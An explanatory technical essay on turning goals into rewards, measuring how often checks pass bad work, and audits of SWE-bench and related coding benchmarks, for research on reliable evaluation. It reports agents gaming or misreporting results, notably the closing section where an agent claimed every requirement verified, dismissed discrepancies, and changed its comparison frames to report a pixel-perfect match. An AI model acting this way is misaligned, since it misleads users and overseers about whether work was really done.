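Some goals are easier to write in logic than as a reward. *Temporal logic* describes sequences of events with operators such as "eventually" and "always", so a user can require a robot to eventually reach a charging station and always avoid the stairs. Most training methods need a number to maximise, so a designer must translate the formula into rewards. The translation works if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of meeting the goal.

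Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that discounted rewards can't do this even for "eventually reach the goal", if the designer must choose them without knowing the environment's probabilities. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. One route reaches the goal immediately with probability 50% and otherwise never does, so its expected reward is 0.5. Another always reaches it, but ten steps later, so its expected reward is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, even though it is more reliable. A discount factor of 0.95 would correct this case, but not one with a long enough delay. The theorem also covers rewards that depend on everything the agent has done so far.

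Averaging rewards over an endless run removes the effect of delay. An agent might earn 1 on every step after it first reaches the goal. Its long-run average is then 1 if it ever gets there and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the goal. For "always avoid the stairs", the agent earns 1 per step until it first touches them and nothing afterwards.

Average rewards are harder to use for goals that must come true again and again, such as "the server makes a backup infinitely often". A policy that is certain to make backups forever, but makes them rarely, can earn a lower average than one that makes them often but has a small chance of stopping for good. Alur and colleagues proved that no single reward rule with finite memory works for this goal in every environment if the rule's only input is whether a backup has happened. They left open whether a rule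 tailored to the environment's states and actions could work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) later translated all temporal-logic goals of this kind into average rewards in a way that preserves optimality.

Even with a correct translation, the designer doesn't know how much training is enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied which temporal-logic goals allow a guarantee that the agent will probably have a nearly optimal policy after a known number of samples. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the required accuracy, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They proved that such a guarantee exists if and only if the goal is always settled within some fixed number of steps, as "reach the goal within 100 steps" is and "eventually reach the goal"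 is not.

The explanation uses two environments with two buttons each. Each time the agent presses a button, one leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent can press again. The environments differ only in which button is which. An agent that always presses the correct button is certain to succeed eventually, however small p is. But an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess until a press has an effect. To choose correctly with probability 90%, it needs at least 1,609 presses if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. If the designer has no lower limit for p, no finite number of presses is guaranteed to be enough.

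A designer who knows the smallest probability in the environment can get a guarantee for "eventually" as well. Agents that work with tools usually have a limited number of turns, so their goals are finite. For these goals, an undiscounted reward of 1 for success at the end is already a correct translation. But an agent that always fails learns nothing from this reward, which is the problem that led designers to use progress bonuses.

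### Paying for each acceptance check

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task's acceptance checks to measure progress. The agents operate simulated apps, and several checks on the final state decide whether a task is done. During training, the system also runs these checks after every turn. The reward for a turn is half the change in the fraction of checks that pass, and a complete success earns another 1.

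In one example, the user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and two other alarms turned off, so there are three checks. An agent that only reads the list of alarms earns 0. An agent that sets the time and turns off one alarm earns 1/6 for each change, or 0.33 in total, and an agent that does everything earns 1.5. With a reward for success alone, the first two agents would get 0. An agent that repeatedly turns an alarm off and on gains nothing, because it loses 1/6 each time it undoes its work.

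Ma, Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps, and tested them on 168 others. The percentages below are averages over three training runs, except those for the untrained models.

| Tasks completed | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8% | 19.5% | 37.3% |
| Best method that rewards only success | 67.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
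| Final progress added to an attempt's total score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| ProCredit | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| ProCredit with a discount factor of 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |

ProCredit helped the smallest model most. For the largest, the gain was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Larger models fail less often, so they have less to learn from failed attempts. Adding the final progress to the total score didn't help consistently, which suggests the benefit comes from crediting the turn that made the progress. These figures are also pass rates, because AppWorld uses its own tests to determine whether a task is complete.

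Discounting hurt performance the most. It gives a larger reward for earlier success, so the agents learned to finish in fewer turns. On the hardest tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model used 24 turns instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

ProCredit's reward looks like potential-based shaping with γ = 1, but it breaks the condition that the potential must be 0 at the end of an attempt. Its final potential is the fraction of checks that pass, so an attempt's total includes a bonus for the state in which it stops. Setting the final potential to 0 would make the shaping theorem apply, but all failed attempts at a task would then have the same total again.

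Instead of the shaping theorem, Ma, Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker result. If some policy always completes the task, the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those that always succeed. The highest possible score is 1.5, and only an attempt that passes every check earns it. A policy that always succeeds exists for each of AppWorld's training tasks, because each task has a reference solution and the apps behave deterministically.

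This result identifies the best policies but, unlike real shaping, doesn't preserve the ranking of the others. Suppose a task has ten checks. One agent finishes it a quarter of the time and otherwise passes no checks, so its expected score is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. Another always passes nine checks but never finishes, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Training would favour the agent that never finishes, even though a perfect policy exists and would score higher than both. The order of the two agents reverses if full progress earns less than about 0.38 instead of 0.5.

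## Measuring how often a check passes bad work

Most everyday tasks have no proof, complete test suite or certificate. A designer can still measure how often a check is wrong, and use that to estimate how strongly a pass indicates that the task was done.

### A bound from passed tests

Suppose an agent has written the sorting function, and a tester runs it on 300 lists picked at random from those that users will submit. All 300 results are right. If the function fails on a share p of real lists, it passes n such tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester finds the p for which this probability is 5%:

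(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. If the function passes all 300 tests, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of real lists. This means that a function that fails on 1% or more of real lists would pass all 300 tests at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that this function fails on less than 1% of them.

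Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. To show that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million passed tests. A single failure among n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), if assessors also use prior beliefs about the program and always assume the worst case that fits their stated beliefs, one failure can make certain requirements impossible to meet, however many later tests the program passes.

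The bound applies only if the tests resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be as likely in testing as it is in operation. If the tester uses only short lists, the bound doesn't cover the long lists that users have.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 300 lists come from ten customers, 30 from each, and the function handles either all of a customer's lists or none. The tester then has only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic in the worst case.

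Finally, the agent must produce its work without knowing the tests, since otherwise it could submit a lookup table. Even an agent that never sees the tests can get a bad function accepted if it can keep submitting new versions until one passes. A version that fails on 1% of lists has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 new random tests. If the agent submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

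Lu discusses the same problem for agents that propose improved versions of themselves, and requires new tests for each version and a limit on the total risk of error. For 20 versions, the tester could allow each a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing, for a total of 5%. Each version then needs 597 new tests instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

### What a pass means depends on the agent

From here on, the *false-pass rate* is the share of bad attempts that pass, and the *false-fail rate* is the share of good attempts that fail. In Sunehag's equation, both were shares of all runs. Suppose a check has a false-pass rate of 10% and no false fails, and two agents each make 1,000 attempts:

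| | Agent that is right 30% of the time | Agent that is right 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempts, which all pass | 300 | 30 |
| Bad attempts that pass | 70 | 97 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 81% | 24% |

The check passes the same share of bad attempts from both agents, but the second agent makes so many bad attempts that most of its passing work is wrong. A user therefore can't tell from the false-pass rate alone how likely passing work is to be correct.

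The false-pass rate can also change with the agent. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared 17 older models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and used a larger test suite to find out which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. The rate rose with the model's accuracy, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

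A pass can still be more trustworthy when the work comes from a stronger model, because that model makes fewer mistakes. If the weaker model were right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%, then at these false-pass rates, 88% of the weaker model's passes would be correct, compared with 97% of the stronger model's. A designer who replaces the agent therefore needs to measure the new agent's accuracy and the check's false-pass rate on its work.

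### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a check has a false-pass rate of 2%, and an agent makes five bad attempts at a task. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ ≈ 9.6%

For ten bad attempts it is 18%. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that reliability figures usually leave out the number of attempts, so a system that allows ten can have the same reported reliability as a system that allows one. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of wrongly passing, but an agent that learns from each rejection may get better at passing the check without getting better at the task.

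Rerunning an unreliable check on the same bad work has a similar effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if a system reruns a check until it passes and doesn't record the attempts, more of the accepted work will have passed by luck.

Retries also give the agent more chances to succeed, and some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that when the check is imperfect, a model's accuracy can't rise above the share of its passing answers that are correct, however often it tries. For many weak models, this limit was lower than a strong model's accuracy on its first attempt.

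Iyengar gives an exact formula for a single task. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s the chance that an attempt passes at all. If the system delivers one of the passing attempts, chosen at random, the chance that it delivers a right answer after N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

For the agent that is right 3% of the time, a is 0.03 and s is 0.127. One attempt delivers a right answer with probability 3% and a wrong one with probability 9.7%. Five attempts raise these probabilities to 11.6% and 37.6%. The probability of delivering a right answer stays below 24% no matter how many attempts the agent makes.

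When tasks differ in difficulty, a pass after many failures deserves less trust than an early one. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent is right 90% of the time on easy tasks and 1% of the time on hard ones, and the false-pass rate is 2%. A pass on the first attempt is wrong about 2% of the time, but if the first pass comes on the sixth attempt, the task is almost certainly hard and the pass is wrong 66% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect for mathematical problems. Human experts who rechecked passing answers also found more errors where the model had needed more attempts.

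A limit on attempts can therefore be worthwhile even if computing costs nothing. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best limit for four models on HumanEval. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each model. If mistakes do enough harm, it is best not to use the model at all.

Better feedback can replace some retries. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that telling coding agents once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of insisting that something was wrong. But the agent then knows those tests, so the tester needs different tests to apply the rule of three.

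### Errors across many milestones

Suppose a plan has ten milestones that together imply the goal, and each has at most a 2% chance of passing wrongly. The chance that at least one passes wrongly is at most 10 × 2% = 20%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. If the errors are independent and each has exactly a 2% chance, the probability is about 18%.

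The 20% bound holds even when errors are related, as they often are in a plan. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that steps share inputs and that the same people often write all the checks. But the bound can become too weak to help. If the agent makes five bad attempts at every milestone, the 2% for each milestone rises to 9.6% and the bound rises to 96%.

To limit the total risk to 1%, the designer must reduce each milestone's risk to 0.1%. To show that a check's false-pass rate is that low, the designer must test it on about 3,000 bad examples, and the check must reject all of them.

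### How *Bounded Loops* decides that a step is done

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, each step has an agent that does the work, a *gate* that checks it, and a limit on the number of attempts. The agent can't change the gate's code or reference data, and the gate never reads the agent's account of its work. The gate returns one of three verdicts: pass, reject, or unable to judge.

No step can be marked as done without a verdict, because only one line of the procedure can mark a step as done, and it does so only if the gate has returned a pass. An earlier line has by then written that verdict to a log. Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so a reader can detect most later edits. The reader needs a copy of the final fingerprint, stored elsewhere, to detect a change to the last entry or a complete rewrite of the log.

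The system can also reopen finished steps. If a step runs out of attempts, the system may send the agent back to an earlier step and restore the attempts for that step and everything that depends on it. To make sure this ends, the whole run has a single repair limit R that the system never resets. If step i allows mᵢ attempts per round, the total number of attempts in a run with n steps is at most

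(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Three steps with four attempts each and two repairs allow at most 36 attempts. The proof resembles the one for a program loop, but it uses two numbers. Each attempt lowers the number of attempts left in the round. A repair raises that number again but lowers the number of repairs left, which never rises. If each step had its own repair limit and a repair reset that limit, a step that always fails could keep reopening an earlier one forever.

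The run may still stop with the task unfinished. The theorem also assumes that every attempt and check finishes, and it excludes runs that wait for a person's approval. Repairs give bad work more chances to pass. In the example, each step can have up to 12 attempts. With a false-pass rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of 12 bad attempts passes is 21.5%.

### Testing checks with damaged work

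People who invent bad examples to test their own check tend to think of mistakes it already covers. To avoid this, Bhardwaj and colleagues took work that their gates had accepted and damaged it without using the gates' code. Their catalogue has 69 tasks, such as reconciling a ledger or checking a contract for required clauses.

Programs produced 171 damaged files for 57 of these tasks by emptying files, filling them with spaces or replacing their contents with filler text. Five AI agents made another 38 after seeing each task's purpose but not its gate. One trick was to keep a contract's required heading but negate the obligation beneath it.

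The researchers fixed each label before running the gate, so a damaged file counted as bad even if the gate accepted it. Mutation testing leaves out changes that make no difference, but if the researchers had done this by discarding every change the gate accepted, the measured false-pass rate would have been zero for any gate.

This method revealed the 47 vacuous checks mentioned earlier. For example, the ledger gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. Bhardwaj and colleagues call all 47 vacuous, but by their own breakdown, a gate passed bad work in only 34 cases, including 14 where it still did so after a partial repair. In two cases a gate rejected good work, and in 11 it reported that it couldn't judge work it should have rejected.

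The last kind of defect also distorted the measurements. At one stage, 84 of the 233 files that programs had edited received no judgement and dropped out of the calculation, which made the false-pass rate for the rest look perfect.

After the repairs, the gates rejected all 209 damaged files. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.4% for the false-pass rate, and the more cautious formula that Bhardwaj and colleagues use gives 1.8%. But they had repaired the gates using the same kinds of damage, so these limits don't apply to other kinds. They then tested the unchanged gates on files that kept their structure but lost their content, such as a contract with all its headings and no text. The gates accepted 14 of 60, or 23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.4% to 35.4%.

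The first count was 21 false passes out of 67, but seven of those files were not clearly bad. For example, one task required tests without fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests had also removed the waiting times. Three of the 14 real false passes came from gates that accepted headings with nothing under them. The researchers had already fixed this fault in a similar gate but hadn't checked the others.

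The 23.3% figure doesn't predict how often the gates would pass an agent's bad work, because agents may make different mistakes. To estimate that rate, a designer needs a sample of the agent's own attempts and a more thorough way to judge them. Iyengar's method uses such a sample, typically 8 to 64 attempts per task, to decide how many attempts and checks to run. In most of its tests on new tasks, the method's choice came within one percentage point of the best available option.

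Measuring false fails also requires running the check on good work. The gates accepted all 62 files with harmless edits, but other checks do worse. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of the tests for a benchmark in which agents revive old software. The audit found 28 defects; 24 caused false fails and two caused false passes. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

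### When the agent supplies the answer

Damaging the work can't reveal faults in the code that reads it. One such fault is self-attestation, where the agent or its work supplies the value under test. Bhardwaj and colleagues found an example in their own system, which required every pass to include a non-blank explanation. The system called the explanation's own method for removing spaces, then checked whether any text was left. In Python, a program can define a custom text type whose method returns "looks-fine" even when the text is empty, so a blank explanation could pass.

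In another case, the test for a software installer replaced the real system with a stand-in that accepted every installation, although many real systems would have refused. An agent creates the same risk when it writes a simulated payment service and uses it to test its own online shop.

A self-attested check is unsound because an agent can submit bad work with whatever value passes. Requiring the work to exist fixes many vacuous checks, but it doesn't help here because nothing is missing. The check has to get the value from a source that the agent can't control. In the first example, the system can remove spaces with Python's built-in method instead of the one in the explanation.

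### Requiring two checks to agree

A designer might add a language-model judge to a test suite and accept only work that passes both. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this can't raise the false-pass rate, however bad the judge is, because any bad attempt that passes both checks also passes the tests. But the judge may reject good work that the tests accept, so the false-fail rate can rise. If the designer instead accepts work that passes either check, the false-pass rate can rise but the false-fail rate can't.

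The benefit of requiring both checks depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the tests pass 10% of bad attempts and all good ones, while the judge passes 20% of bad attempts and 85% of good ones. If their errors are independent, 2% of bad attempts pass both.

If instead the judge accepts every bad attempt that passes the tests, the false-pass rate stays at 10%, and adding the judge makes a pass less reliable. For the agent that is right 3% of the time, 97 bad attempts in 1,000 still pass, but the number of good attempts that pass falls from 30 to about 25, so the share of passes that are correct falls from 24% to 21%.

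The theorem also covers only one attempt at a time. Suppose an agent is right 30% of the time, can try up to five times and stops at the first pass. With the tests alone, it delivers bad work on 17.0% of tasks. Adding this judge raises that to 18.5%, because when the judge rejects a good attempt, the agent may try again and pass with bad work.

Asking several judges and following the majority has mixed results for the same reason. Iyengar studied eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems, where at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but barely changed how often the system delivered a right answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges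 shared fewer mistakes. Nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the system delivered right answers up to 4.8 percentage points more often.

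## What passing the tests shows about software agents' work

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well their checks worked by damaging good work. Researchers who study coding agents can also look for faults in work that has already passed a widely used test suite. Most of these studies use SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of real programming tasks. An agent can pass such a benchmark by tampering with the tests or looking up the answer, but it can also attempt the task honestly and make a mistake that the tests miss.

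### How SWE-bench decides that an issue is resolved

The benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an *issue*, a public report that describes a bug or asks for a feature. A developer later resolved each issue with a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers reviewed and *merged* into the official code. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a *patch*, its own set of changes.

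According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), two groups of tests decide whether the patch counts as a solution:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the fix, so a failure shows that the patch has broken something else.

The patch has to pass every test in both groups, and the agent can't see any of them.

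The first group of tests prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the tests in a pull request validate one specific change and don't set a standard for every possible solution. Maintainers can also read that change and discuss it with its developer, so they don't rely on the tests alone. SWE-bench applies the same tests, without a reviewer, to patches that the developer never saw. This procedure doesn't ensure that the tests are sound or complete for the issue.

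In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. Companies used this smaller version, SWE-bench Verified, to report their models' progress, and most of the audits concern it.

### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three agents had used to pass tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the researchers first ran all the tests in each project and found that 68 of the patches, or 7.8%, had broken something. They didn't count patches that failed only tests of coding conventions, such as spaces at the end of a line.

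The researchers built PatchDiff to find faults that no existing test covered. It uses a language model to write tests that the agent's patch passes and the human fix fails, or the reverse. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%). The researchers read 77 of these patches closely and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what should happen. For example, one issue describes a crash when a user saves a certain kind of figure. The human fix keeps the figure's drawing surface available after the user loads it again, while the agent's patch leaves it empty, and the issue doesn't specify which behaviour is right.

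Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test in the project. Eleven of the 22 solved the reported problem but broke something else. One of these eleven was meant to fix a geometry function that rejected ordinary points with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when a certain option was in use. The human developer corrected how the function recognises imaginary numbers. The agent switched off the check whenever the option was in use, which removed the error but also made the function accept points with imaginary coordinates.

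From this sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. The estimate counts every undecided patch as right. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

The 11% is a share of the attempts that passed, while a false-pass rate is the share of bad attempts that pass. The three agents made 1,500 attempts, and 623 failed. If all 623 were bad, there were about 720 bad attempts in total, of which 97 passed, so the false-pass rate was about 13%.

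In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests by having GPT-4o write additional ones. When an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case. One issue concerned a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and should handle missing data. The original test included only cases in which x and y were both missing. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if their lengths differed. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x was missing.

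They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. On the 26 in SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong, and on the 23 in SWE-bench Lite, another selection, 170 of 599 were wrong. These rates apply only to tasks with known gaps in their tests, so they don't estimate the share of wrong patches in the whole benchmark.

The researchers also found that SWE-bench sometimes recorded test results incorrectly. It extracts each test's name and result from a text log, and it could record a comment as the test's name when an entry ran over two lines. Even a well-written test can't reject a wrong patch if the software doesn't register its result. About 54% of the tasks had errors in their lists of tests. Correcting the program that reads the logs exposed 143 wrong patches, some of which the new tests had also caught. The corrections affected about a quarter of the entries on the SWE-bench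 Verified leaderboard and left the top two agents tied for first.

*Property-based testing* can find cases that a developer didn't think of. The developer states a property that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and a tool generates the inputs. For the curve-fitting function, a suitable property might be that rows with a missing value don't affect the curve. A tool that removed values at random would soon produce a row missing only x.

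Anthropic describes an agent that infers such properties from a program's comments, documentation, function names and type annotations, then writes tests for them. Its researchers consider the method suitable for many *logic bugs*, in which a program does the wrong thing but may not crash. Because the properties come from descriptions of the code, the tests are less likely to treat a faulty function's output as correct. But a test based on an outdated comment may report a bug in a function that works as its developers now intend.

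### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch that used any other name failed.
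- In 18.8%, the tests required additional functionality. One pull request had fixed three separate issues, but the agent received the description of only one and still had to pass the tests for all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for a model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are still 16% of all 500, and the tasks it didn't audit may include others. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the benchmark and how the research group runs it, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

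An agent can pass an overly strict test if it already knows a detail that the test requires but the task description doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue didn't explicitly mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, and for some tasks all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the task's ID.

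A patch that an agent remembers may be correct, so passing with it isn't necessarily a false pass. But the agent's pass rate no longer indicates how often it would resolve an issue it hasn't seen. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for this reason and because of the flawed tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best pass rate on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, using a filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher reviewed these with the help of AI agents and found 200 broken, while five engineers reviewed them separately and found 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation.

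If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It could pass some of these with an incomplete fix, because their tests barely cover the requested feature. It could pass others by guessing or remembering a requirement that the task description leaves out.

False passes and false fails can cancel out in a benchmark score, as they do in Sunehag's equation. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 6.4% of all attempts by their three agents were false passes. If false fails were equally common, the average score would be correct, but about one attempt in eight would have the wrong result.

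### What maintainers want beyond passing tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the code. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

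The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their adjusted test scores.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers judge models' patches as inconsistently as they judge human patches. If they recognised some human patches from years before, the comparison may be unfair to the models. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers not to penalise a patch for lacking tests, which helped the models. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. But the one-attempt result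 does apply to a user who accepts an agent's work as soon as the tests pass.

The maintainers also read 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of these issues. OpenAI's audit measured something different, so its results don't necessarily conflict with this finding. An agent can write a bad patch for a task whose tests would also have rejected a good one. The sample is also small enough that the tests could have wrongly rejected valid patches for up to about 16% of such issues.

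The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: the patch didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or it was badly written or didn't follow the project's standards. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are false passes on any reasonable reading of the goal. Whether a badly written patch is also a false pass depends on who set the task. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care how it's written. Maintainers have to understand and change the code for years, so if they set the task and would reject a patch for being badly written, readable code is part of the goal.

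This difference also helps explain why METR's figure is so much higher than the 11% that Wang, Pradel and Liu reported in the PatchDiff study. They judged only how the program behaved and counted a patch as wrong only when they were certain.

### Grading whether a change is good enough to merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers created the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote a list of criteria for every task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a patch must meet before the maintainers would merge it. The others, such as readability, affect only the score.

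The criteria cover several things that SWE-bench leaves out. An agent's own tests must fail on the original code, as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests do. The patch may change only what the task requires, and it must pass the project's build and formatting checks. A language model judges whether the code follows the project's conventions.

A language model can reduce false fails by adapting the tests to the function names the agent chose, which would have helped with `get_annotation`. The task's author also tries to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass and checks that an unusual but correct one passes. These steps address both false passes and false fails, but anyone relying on the result also has to trust the models that adapt the tests and judge the code.

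A patch can behave correctly and still fail. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle all of a program's warnings. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer therefore required the whole message to go through the function before the patch could be accepted.

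OpenAI's reviewers complained about tests with unstated requirements, while Cognition deliberately keeps its descriptions short so that agents have to infer what the maintainer wants. An unstated requirement is fair if a competent contributor could infer it from the request and the existing code. The request here does not mention long messages, but it covers all warnings, and the later lines are part of a warning, so the requirement seems fair. No contributor could have inferred the name `get_annotation` in the same way.

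Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a harder version of the benchmark, with stricter criteria, more projects, and new kinds of task, such as security patches. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Six models that scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

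A patch that fails a blocker scores 0, and any other patch gets a weighted average of the criteria it meets, so these scores are not the percentage of patches that a maintainer would merge. A model's average score can't be higher than the share of its patches that clear all the blockers, which means that share is at least 45.5% for Opus 5.5. The criteria also only approximate a maintainer's decision. Cognition reports that the first version was 81% more accurate than SWE-Bench Pro, but describes this in one place as fewer false passes and in another as fewer false passes and false failures.

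Stricter standards can also change which model looks best. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic rate and a stricter rate for each model on a benchmark from the company Snorkel. Only the stricter rate includes design preferences and the score from a judge of "taste".

| Model | Basic solve rate | Solve rate with design quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
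| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest rate on the basic measure but the lowest on the stricter one. A team that chose its agent by the basic rate would get the one whose solutions most often have design problems. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### When the agent reports that it has verified everything

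Outside a benchmark, a user may have no hidden tests and see only the agent's closing report. The 35 self-certified failures in *Finding the Right Fit* came from the model Kimi K3, which the researchers ran in the openJiuwen software framework on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks. In all 35 closing reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. It wrote no closing report for the other ten tasks it failed.

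These figures cover only failed tasks, so they don't show how often such a claim is false. The agent passed 18 of the 63 tasks. If it made the same claim on all 18, then 18 of its 53 claims, or 34%, were true.

In three of the failed runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and explained it away, for instance as a fault in its own test program. Each time, the hidden tests failed on the point it had dismissed.

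In another task, the agent had to design the chip for an 8-bit game console so that its simulated video output matched a reference picture exactly. The agent couldn't see the picture, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared that model's output with the chip's. Its repairs reduced the number of mismatched pixels by a factor of more than 100. It then changed the comparison to use frame 60 from its software model and frame 40 from the chip. The mismatch fell to zero, and the agent reported a pixel-perfect result. In the hidden test, 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. With different surrounding software, the same AI model fixed the remaining defect and passed.

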